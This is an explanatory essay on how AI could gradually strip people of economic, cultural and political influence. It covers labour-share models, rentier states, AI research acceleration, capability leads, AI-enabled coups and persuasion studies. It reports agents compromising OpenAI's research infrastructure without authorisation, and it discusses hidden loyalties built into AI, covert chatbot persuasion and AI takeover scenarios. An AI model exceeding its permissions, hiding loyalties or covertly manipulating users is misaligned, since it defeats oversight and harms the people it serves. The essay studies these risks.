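Yet governments also have reasons to look after people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work and cost most rich countries a great deal, but democracies treat them fairly generously, partly because they vote. This suggests that votes can protect people the economy doesn't need. However, pensioners may also benefit because workers expect to retire one day and officials have parents who depend on pensions. No country has yet tested how well votes protect people when almost nobody's work is needed.

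### What ties culture to people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. They compare it to evolution, with recipes, songs and religions competing to spread. An idea can spread even if it harms people, but the harm has always been limited because ideas need living people to carry them, and a community ruined by its beliefs can't pass them on.

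AI could remove this limit, because it can write a song, recommend it and increasingly act as its audience. Ideas might then spread because they are easy for machines to copy, whether or not they do people any good. Kulveit and colleagues' example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was small, and people shared the story because it fascinated them, so human taste still had a large influence on what spread.

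Human culture could flourish even as it lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists now have better tools and larger audiences, although those cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In the absolute version, AI systems would produce culture mainly for one another, and people would be targets for manipulation or recruits in disputes they didn't understand.

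Sharma and colleagues describe a way this could begin before AI acts on its own. People will probably compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against AI alone. For example, a columnist who lets an assistant choose her opinions might write five times as many columns as her rivals. If she drives them out of business, readers get more opinions that nobody fully holds. This mechanism is plausible, but we can't tell from the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied whether it is happening.

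Culture is the hardest part of the argument to test. Workers can compare this year's wages with last year's, but Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want, so people whose values had drifted might be quite satisfied with the result. Businesses also still have a strong commercial reason to please human audiences, because advertisers and subscribers pay for human attention. That reason weakens only if people have much less money to spend.

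### How a loss in one spreads to the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread through the same connections that people usually expect to help these systems correct one another. A government can regulate a company, for example, and a newspaper can embarrass a government. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

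Suppose an AI company replaces a large part of a country's workforce. It spends its profits on lobbying and advertising, which turns its economic power into political and cultural power. The government taxes the company to support the people who lost their jobs, which gives them an income but leaves them dependent on the government. To protect people from propaganda, the government then takes control of what AI systems may tell them, which also gives it a powerful tool for its own propaganda. Both remedies make people rely more on a government that has less and less reason to listen to them.

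People could lose control without anyone wanting them to. Companies want profits, governments want to keep up with rival countries, and many people like their AI companions. But economies, states and cultures can also correct one another. A popular movement can change the law, and the law can change what companies do. Kulveit and colleagues show that these systems could fail together, but not how often the corrections would fail.

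### What happens to wages if computers can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the labour share, assuming that computers can do any job, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo, who is on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, which doesn't. In the model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because it isn't worth the computing power.

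People still earn wages in this economy, but only up to the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If a firm can replace a plumber's work for £40,000 a year, it has no reason to pay her more than that. Her wage then stays near that level while the rest of the economy grows. Labour's share of output can therefore be no larger than:

human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute is the computing power needed to reproduce everyone's work. If machines have the same amount of compute, labour's share of income is at most 50%. If they have 19 times as much, it is at most 5%, and it approaches zero as machine compute keeps growing.

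Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less outside the zone than they could make inside it, the economy would gain by moving them there, which means it wasn't using their work efficiently. In the tax example, total wages would stay at 60 or more, so with a labour share of 5%, output would have to be at least 1,200 rather than 300. A strike would still cost the government only 5% of its revenue, so workers lose their leverage even if Restrepo is right about wages. Restrepo makes a similar point about meaning, writing that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed."

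The guarantee about wages is fragile. A zone without AI would have to compete with AI businesses for land and energy. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, but someone who rents a flat and owns no land could still be worse off. The guarantee also covers only total wages, so some workers could lose heavily. If computing power limits automation, wages adjust gradually. If software is the limit, a whole occupation's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns its last remaining task.

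*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a published reply to Restrepo, calls the gains to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and might lose from more of it. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Restrepo's model also assumes that workers receive what their work is worth, but the owners of AI might gain so much political power that this would no longer be true.

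Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will keep growing as easily as it has. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018, though specialised AI chips kept improving for longer. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together have the computing power of between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains, so the labour share could take a long time to approach zero. It would get there sooner if replacing a worker takes much less computing than imitating a brain, which seems likely for many office jobs.

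### The intelligence curse and the states that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money, usually from oil, without taxing people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to put many more governments in this position, a danger they call the "intelligence curse". They argue that powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in money or can threaten their power. Once AI brings in the money, a government has less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still want human teachers.

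Drago and Laine think this curse would be stronger than the one in oil states. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to build up other industries, and an oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials. They suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. In 2022 it was 11.5% in the average rich country, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI pushed the company share in other countries toward those levels, it would be a sign that the curse was beginning.

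However, not all oil states treat their people badly. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both later had slightly more than $8,000 a year in resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the units of text that AI models process, is wrong to list Oman, alongside Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, as a country where most people live in abject poverty.

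Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, and the rulers used public services to win people over. Oil-rich states that faced such a threat later had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher than those that didn't. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because rulers treated them as a military problem. Poorer governments facing revolt found it harder to pay for both soldiers and schools.

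This evidence partly supports the intelligence curse. Oman's rulers had little need for people's taxes but feared the people, so they treated them well. If AI surveillance and weapons removed that fear, a government might have no reason to be generous. But Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last once they exist, because cutting them gives the opposition something to organise around.

Norway offers a more hopeful example. It already had a stable democracy, working courts and an active press when it discovered oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but strong democracies did not. That is good news for countries that are democratic now. But most of Norway's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work, so its example doesn't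 show what would happen if they were no longer needed.

The wider statistics on oil are also disputed. Eibl and Hertog point out that many studies compare oil states with other countries of the same average income. Oil inflates that income, so these studies often compare a poor country that struck oil with a rich one that has had good schools for a century. This makes the effects of oil look worse than they are.

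### Early signs in jobs

Call centres are an obvious place to look for lost jobs because chatbots answer routine questions well. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier.

The timing fits the rise of chatbots, but customers have also been moving to websites and apps for years, and companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic. The jobs may also be moving abroad. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which runs many call centres, is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. AI may be helping it grow. Emma Harrington, an economist quoted in Fortune (2026), suggests that better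 language tools make it easier to hire workers abroad. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. So AI could move a call-centre job from Ohio to Manila, at least until it can do the job itself.

The slowdown extends beyond call centres. Newsway's *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis that found slower job growth since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI, especially in Germany, Australia and the United States. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, because interest rates were also rising sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back after a hiring boom.

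These figures measure employment, which is only loosely connected to influence. A country could lose all its call centres and remain a healthy democracy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as AI's share of economic output and of major company decisions, and how strongly voting still affects policy. Governments could start collecting some of these now, while AI's role is small.

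### Whether people would put up with it

If millions of people in a country were losing their influence, there would probably be unrest. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of a gradual loss of influence leave out this conflict. They describe feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that could slow it down, such as protests, strikes and new laws. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier threatened workers were.

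Expectations could change what happens. If enough people believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. A prediction that AI will disempower people might have the opposite effect, because those who fear this may act to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development, possibly before very capable AI exists. Reactions would also differ between countries. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control of its economy, so people's loss of influence seems unlikely to be the same everywhere.

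The criticism that the story is too smooth is fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect people and countries that refuse AI to lose out to those that accept it, and they expect AI-assisted police to handle unrest. Jedlička's own examples are mixed. The machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. Jedlička also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen its targets, and that disempowerment could continue for many years before any revolt.

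Resistance also requires bargaining power. The screenwriters had it because the studios needed scripts. In the tax example, a strike costs the government 60% of its revenue at the start and 5% at the end, so workers who wait until the harm is obvious will have lost most of their bargaining power. Conflict is therefore most likely to change the outcome if it comes early, when many people may still be benefiting from AI.

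*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a simpler objection by asking whether people could respond to the problems as they emerge. They often can. For example, unemployed people benefit from programmes that governments created after earlier crises. But timing is a problem here too, because a booming economy could hide a loss of influence, and the people who profit from AI would have more money to spend on opposing reform.

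Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI's earnings, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. They admit that limits on AI would mostly delay the process, because each limit means giving up some benefit and creates an advantage for whoever evades it. They think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Alaska does something similar with oil, paying residents a yearly dividend from a state fund. Such payments would replace lost wages but not the power to withhold work. People would be in a stronger position if they owned shares in the computing power than if they relied on each year's government budget, because a government would have to take away their shares to cut off their income.

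### Asking a loyal AI for advice

Some critics see no reason why people would drift into powerlessness if companies learn to build AI that reliably does what its user wants. Before changing how a company or country works, people could ask their AI whether the change would leave them without power, and reject it if so. They wouldn't have to be noble or well organised to do this, because shareholders, board members and voters all want to keep the power they have.

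Kulveit, answering such critics online, questions who the "we" doing the asking would be. Chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time serving the organisations they lead, and often can't change direction by themselves. He also imagines a person who gets honest advice from an AI but can't use it. The AI confirms that the country is heading for disempowerment and that its government needs massive reform. But it can't explain how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and the government's overseers supervise the AI. Kulveit also doubts that companies are seriously trying to build AI that is loyal to each user.

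His question about who would do the asking is the better reply. A factory owner may learn from her AI that automation is reducing the whole town's influence, but if she alone refuses to automate, she loses her business and the town still loses its influence. The supervised AI example is less convincing for democracies, where people can legally campaign for massive reform and a ban on AI advice about political reform would itself be a clear warning.

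Another defender of the argument imagines two rival teams of people and AI. Both tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, but the second insists that its people stay in charge. The defender expects the first team to win and its people to lose control. A critic replies that keeping people in charge could put a team at almost no disadvantage, because a loyal AI could pursue power just as hard and let its people decide how to use it.

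They disagree mainly about whether staying in charge sets a team back once or keeps slowing it down. Suppose both teams start with equal resources, which would normally grow by 10% a year. If staying in charge uses up a tenth of the cautious team's resources once, its share of the combined total stays at about 47%. If it instead slows the team's growth to 9% a year, the team's share falls to about 39% after 50 years, and at 5% growth it falls to about 9%. Learning to build loyal AI might be a one-time setback, but waiting for a person to approve every decision keeps slowing the team, and the disadvantage grows as AI gets faster.

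### When people keep their formal rights

Shareholders could go on electing directors, and voters governments, after AI had taken over most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these rights would become empty, because politicians would rely on AI to draft and explain laws, and the people supposed to oversee the AI would need more AI to understand it. The British monarch's approval is a similar formality, still required for every Act of Parliament but not refused since 1708.

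Kings are an awkward example for the gradual account, though. As a critic of Kulveit and colleagues points out, monarchs rarely gave up power without a fight. England's kings lost much of theirs through civil war and revolution, and later monarchs knew that Louis XVI had been executed. That looks more like a violent takeover in a few countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others, than a slow drift that nobody noticed.

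Owning capital may not protect people's power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats were very wealthy when the industrial revolution began, yet still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs could own mills and stand for Parliament. AI systems have no such rights, so people would still legally own the companies AI ran. Owners who could still replace the AI and spend the profits would have real power, even if they understood little of the daily business.

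For this reason, several critics think a few people keeping control is more likely than everyone losing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that a gradual catastrophe is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals. The critic who thought owners of loyal AI could stay in charge while giving up little added that the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring.

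## How a lead in capability could become power, and for whom

People who own loyal AI can rule through it only if a lead in AI gives them control over everyone else. The claim that it would goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design another better one, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

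Good said little about who would rule, a subject the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its lead in technology and other means is large enough for complete world domination. Whether any project gets one depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it, compared with the gap between rivals, which is usually a few months to a few years. If the change took a few days, the leader would finish before the runner-up had started. If it took decades, several projects would probably stay close together.

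### The steps between capability and control

Suppose a company's AI designs a battery that stores twice as much energy as any other. The company now has a capability that its rivals lack, but no power over anyone. To gain power, it needs resources such as money, lithium and factories. It also needs the ability to act, which means building permits, workers or robots, and access to the company's bank accounts if the AI is to run the business itself. Finally, it must face no effective opposition. A rival can take the battery apart and copy it, a court can break up the company, and carmakers can refuse to sign its contracts.

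Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish similar conditions for AI that acts on its own: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They say that even a combination of these does not guarantee a catastrophe. They also reject multiplying such factors into one risk score, because people can do great harm with AI that has hardly any autonomy.

Success at one step does make the others easier. A company that sells the best battery earns money it can spend on factories, lawyers and lobbyists. Software capability is especially easy to turn into other advantages, because its owner can run thousands of copies in many industries at once. This is a good reason to take the argument seriously, but the owner still has to turn capability into those advantages, and other people can interfere.

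### Where knowing more does not bring control

In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis showed at a Vienna hospital that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution. But he could not make other doctors act on what he knew. Most of his profession rejected the idea, and he soon lost his post.

More intelligence may also add little when a system is hard to predict. Since the 1980s, weather forecasters have extended useful forecasts by only about one day per decade, even though computing power has grown enormously. Small errors in measurement grow into large errors in the forecast within a week or two. Even a perfect forecast would not enable anyone to stop a hurricane.

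A lead in weapons comes closer to power, but the historical evidence is mixed there too. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, but it never turned that lead into control of the world. It had few bombs at first, its voters wanted the troops home, and the Soviet army already occupied half of Europe. Discussing this case, Bostrom suggests that an AI might be less restrained because it would not have a government's scruples, caution or internal quarrels.

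Hernán Cortés's conquest of Mexico better supports the view that a lead in capability would be decisive. He landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Steel, horses and guns helped him, but so did smallpox and many thousands of Indigenous allies who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. A small group with better technology can therefore win quickly if it can recruit enough other people. An AI, or somebody using one, might recruit them with money, promises or persuasion.

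### AI that does AI research

Good's intelligence explosion needs AI that can improve AI. In 2026 the leading companies began to publish figures on how much of this work their models already do. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted 3.1 workdays of agent activity in its research organisation for every workday of human labour. The November instalment estimated that in October, without human intervention, the agents completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

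The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers also changed what they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from their choosing more suitable tasks. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

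OpenAI's September report says that people still set the company's priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained of "AI slop" and weak research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. Agents are also getting better at designing tests for AI, though they still do it badly. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

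OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If a team with 60% of its people and the agents could do as much as the full team without them, the agents would multiply each person's output by about 1.7. This is weak evidence of the real gain, because the choice was hypothetical and the respondents' employer makes the agents, but it suggests that a company denied such agents would be at a considerable disadvantage.

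#### Whether the loop speeds up

AI that helps to build better AI does not automatically cause an explosion. Suppose researchers and their agents take six months to build the next version, and each new version doubles the speed of research. The easy improvements come first, so each version also takes more work than the one before:

- If each version takes 1.5 times as much work, the next one needs 6 × 1.5 / 2 = 4.5 months and the one after that about 3.4. Progress speeds up.
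- If each version takes three times as much work, the next one needs nine months and the one after that 13.5. Progress slows down, although the agents are better every time.

In Bostrom's formula, the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by how hard the system is to improve. Progress also depends on computing power, which limits how fast experiments can run. If half of the original six months was spent waiting for experiments, doubling the speed of everything else would cut the total only to 4.5 months, even if the work got no harder. Better agents alone could not bring it below three months unless they learned the same things from fewer experiments.

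Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, examines each part of the loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026), whose title refers to METR's investigation of Anthropic. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in AI recently produced a large increase in useful labour. The link from labour to total research effort has held up better than some economists expected. Progress roughly doubled in speed even though computing power did not grow any faster, which rules out the view that a shortage of computing would cancel almost any gain from extra labour. A shortage could still matter later, and he regards an intelligence explosion as "far from inevitable".

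The evidence for that doubling is incomplete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figure covers only clearly defined tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the historical rate, according to The Rundown AI. Without a controlled experiment, METR had to judge how much of the change came from AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found acceleration mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the modern name for Good's loop), Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But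 a bottleneck in research judgment might not appear until the agents had taken over nearly everything else.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the time horizons of leading models were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. If a rival follows the same path some months behind, the ratio between the two horizons is:

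ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If task horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer with a three-month lead can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival can (2^(3/3.6)). If the leader could do 40-hour tasks, the rival could do tasks of about 22 hours. If horizons doubled every month, the same lead would be a factor of 8 (2^3), and the rival could do only 5-hour tasks.

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months | Doubling every month |
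|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 | 64 |
| 12 months | 10 | about 100 | 4,096 |

If the doubling time halves, a lead of the same number of months squares the ratio between the leader's time horizon and a follower's. Faster research therefore worries people who care about power, even if every company speeds up equally. For horizons to double every month, progress would have to be 3.6 times as fast as now. Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times faster once AI research is fully automated, even without an intelligence explosion. If the present pace sped up by that much and horizons grew proportionally faster, they would double every 1.2 months at the top of his range, and a three-month lead would make the leader's horizon 5.7 times as long as the follower's.

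If the leader and a rival improve at the same steady pace, a rival that is three months behind today will still be three months behind next year, and the ratio of their horizons will still be 1.8. The leader pulls away if it alone speeds up, which could happen because, as The Rundown AI notes, companies can use their best models internally before anyone else has access to them. If the leader's horizon doubled every 1.8 months while the rival's kept doubling every 3.6, the ratio would rise from 1.8 to about 18 within a year.

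Rivals can narrow a lead because they read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that such information could help rivals catch up.

### Why a ratio of time horizons is not a ratio of power

A factor of 8 in time horizon doesn't mean that the leader's AI is eight times as capable, let alone that the leader is eight times as powerful. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR finds a model's horizon by fitting a curve that predicts its chance of success from how long a task takes a human expert. The horizon is therefore measured in hours, and hours are only loosely related to difficulty.

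In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a system whose time horizon is ten times a rival's can have a small or a large lead in capability, depending on how long the two horizons are.

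The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would affect the leader and the rival alike, so it matters less for the ratio of their horizons than for claims that AI can now do a day's or a week's work.

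Real work is also messier than a test. OpenAI's agents completed just under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its staff gave them, so their 50% horizon on that work is a few hours at most. Faisal reports that recent models can finish METR tasks that would take a person about a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times the one seen inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. Faisal puts those internal horizons at only about 16 and 9 minutes. Some of the gap may come from staff asking for things that no one could do, a point Naam includes in his replies to critics. Even so, a company with a long lead on METR's chart might have a much shorter lead in its own work.

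These measures leave out money, weapons, votes and allies. If two companies have the same number of chips, the one whose model has the longer horizon can do harder work, but a rival with ten times the chips can run many more copies of its own model. The ratio can also understate a lead. A small difference in skill can decide who breaks into a computer system if its security stops every attack the weaker model can devise but not the best attack from a slightly stronger one.

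### Who would hold the power

If a lead turned into power, AI systems might hold that power themselves, and no person could then correct, replace or switch them off. The systems might instead obey a few people, who could overrule everyone else. Or several companies and governments might have AI of similar strength, so that none of them could do much without the others' cooperation or tolerance.

Whether AI systems or a few people end up in charge depends largely on whom the systems obey. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that training ran on, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Agents can therefore already act without their owner's authorisation, though in this case the owner could still stop them. If companies learn to make AI reliably obedient, the danger of AI taking control will fall, but that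 won't stop a few people from taking control and may help them, since the docile machine Good hoped for would be just as useful to a dictator.

Power shared among rivals is safer in one respect, because each can resist the others. But it could still exclude nearly everyone, for example if four company heads decided everything among themselves. Rivalry can also push rivals to hand decisions to AI sooner than they would like, which is one way people could lose influence without anyone seizing it.

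#### Taking over a state with few helpers

Anyone trying to seize a state has needed many people to go along with it, and those people could refuse. In March 1920, troops under Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin and declared a new German government. Civil servants refused to carry out its orders, workers went on a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days. In August 1991, hardliners failed to take over the Soviet Union, partly because elite troops would not storm the building where their opponents had gathered.

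Davidson had argued in 2025, with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, that AI could remove this need. Their report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes how a head of state, a military leader or the head of an AI company might use AI in place of the officials and soldiers whose consent used to matter. They identify dangers in who commands the AI and who has access to it:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to them. A government department run this way would have nobody left to resign or leak a document.
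- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI that other people use. A system that served a ministry well for years might then side with its maker in a crisis.
- A few people could have sole access to AI with an unusual ability to plan, develop weapons or break into computers, so that nobody else could match them.

This argument is more convincing for office work than for control of the streets. AI can already draft orders, answer letters and monitor accounts, which is much of the work that civil servants refused to do for Kapp. It cannot yet occupy a city, so a would-be ruler will still need soldiers until robots can do that. But fewer soldiers might be enough if software filled the rest of the chain of command, and any soldier who refused orders would have fewer people to join him.

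Opponents may have AI too. If a parliament, a court and the newspapers use systems nearly as good as the president's, they have a better chance of noticing what is happening and organising against it. They could probably still do this if the president's systems had time horizons 1.8 times as long as theirs, but perhaps not if the horizons were several hundred times as long. Sole access to AI therefore matters more in this argument than a high level of ability that everyone shares.

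Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules that stop AI from helping anyone seize power, to check models for hidden loyalties, and to give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. These proposals are sensible, but they depend on the cooperation of some of the people they are meant to restrain. A law against building a secret loyalty into an army's software is of little use if the only people able to inspect the software work for the person it is loyal to. Outside inspectors would therefore have to be in place well before a crisis.

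#### Lepore's artificial state

The historian Jill Lepore worries about a slower change that needs no coup. In a 2024 *New Yorker* article and her 2026 book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, she argues that companies are taking over work that democratic states used to do. Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026) quotes her as saying that the public would then be governed "not by the consent of people but by machines that are making decisions". The companies that own the machines would be in control. She thinks this artificial state is still being built.

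Her examples begin with everyday annoyances, such as having to talk to a machine when booking by phone or calling customer service. She asks who decided that people should live this way. People now also get news and information about elections through a few companies' networks, which sort people into groups and separate them from their neighbours. She calls this the "factory farming of public life". The process began before AI, but AI speeds it up when voters ask a chatbot for political advice instead of talking to a local representative.

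Lepore is right that a company can acquire public power without anybody voting to give it away. But the idea of an artificial state covers very different degrees of control. A company that answers a city's phone calls has some influence over residents, but the city can end the contract. If the company decided who received housing and the council could no longer overrule it, the company would be governing. Most of the examples in Tech Times UK's account are closer to the first case.

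Lepore also rejects the claim that this future is inevitable, calling it a "bogus premise". She expects people to rebel against it, and her title mentions a fall as well as a rise. That makes her more hopeful than most writers on AI and power, although a rebellion could fail.

### Whether AI can talk people round

A ruler who could persuade everyone would have little need for soldiers. Bostrom listed social manipulation as one of the skills that would give an AI an advantage, and experiments in 2026 began to measure this skill.

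*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is especially interesting because people gave money, whereas many studies of persuasion only ask them to move a slider on a screen.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to what the owner of a popular assistant could do in secret. In its experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

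AI can be very persuasive when someone argues with it about one topic, but slipping the argument into other conversations did very little. That is reassuring about hidden persuasion, but less so in a close election, where 1 point can decide the result and a company could reach tens of millions of people at almost no extra cost. However, the experiment measured opinions about a policy, and people may hold their choice of party more firmly.

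Open persuasion has a large effect, but rivals can use it too. If every party has an equally good chatbot, voters hear several strong cases and the advantages may largely cancel out. A party or company would gain much more if it alone had such a chatbot, or if it controlled the assistant most people used. It would still have to get people to listen, whereas participants in an experiment have already agreed to do so.

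### How concentrated AI is now

By several measures, a small number of companies control the means of building leading AI. Among these companies, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion for the same four in 2025. Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, so the total overstates their spending on AI.

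AI computing power is concentrated too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its data and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80%, up from 40% in 2019, which leaves universities and governments a small share. The exact shares are uncertain because the data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total in early 2025 and may have missed secret machines. Nvidia designs most of the chips. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres.

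The leading AI companies reach more people than all but a few governments do. Google's AI summaries alone have more than 2 billion users. But people can change their search engine in a minute, so a company has less control over its users than it would over the same number of employees, or a government over the same number of citizens. Leaving is harder once an assistant holds years of a person's letters, appointments and medical questions.

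Ability is less concentrated than spending. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front, and the best open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, are only months behind. If they are six months behind, the leading models' time horizons are 3.2 times as long, based on the present pace in the table above. The real gap is wider, because the leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

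### What stands in the way

Competition is the most immediate obstacle to any one company's dominance. A company that raises its prices or slants its assistant's answers can lose customers to another. Competition does less to protect people from the leading companies as a group, and it could end if one began to improve much faster than the rest.

Open-weight models offer some protection even then, since nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. They also spread dangerous abilities to people whom no company can cut off. A small firm might be able to download a leading model but not afford the chips to use it on a large scale. The supply of new open-weight models depends on a few developers, most of them Chinese, who could keep their next models private.

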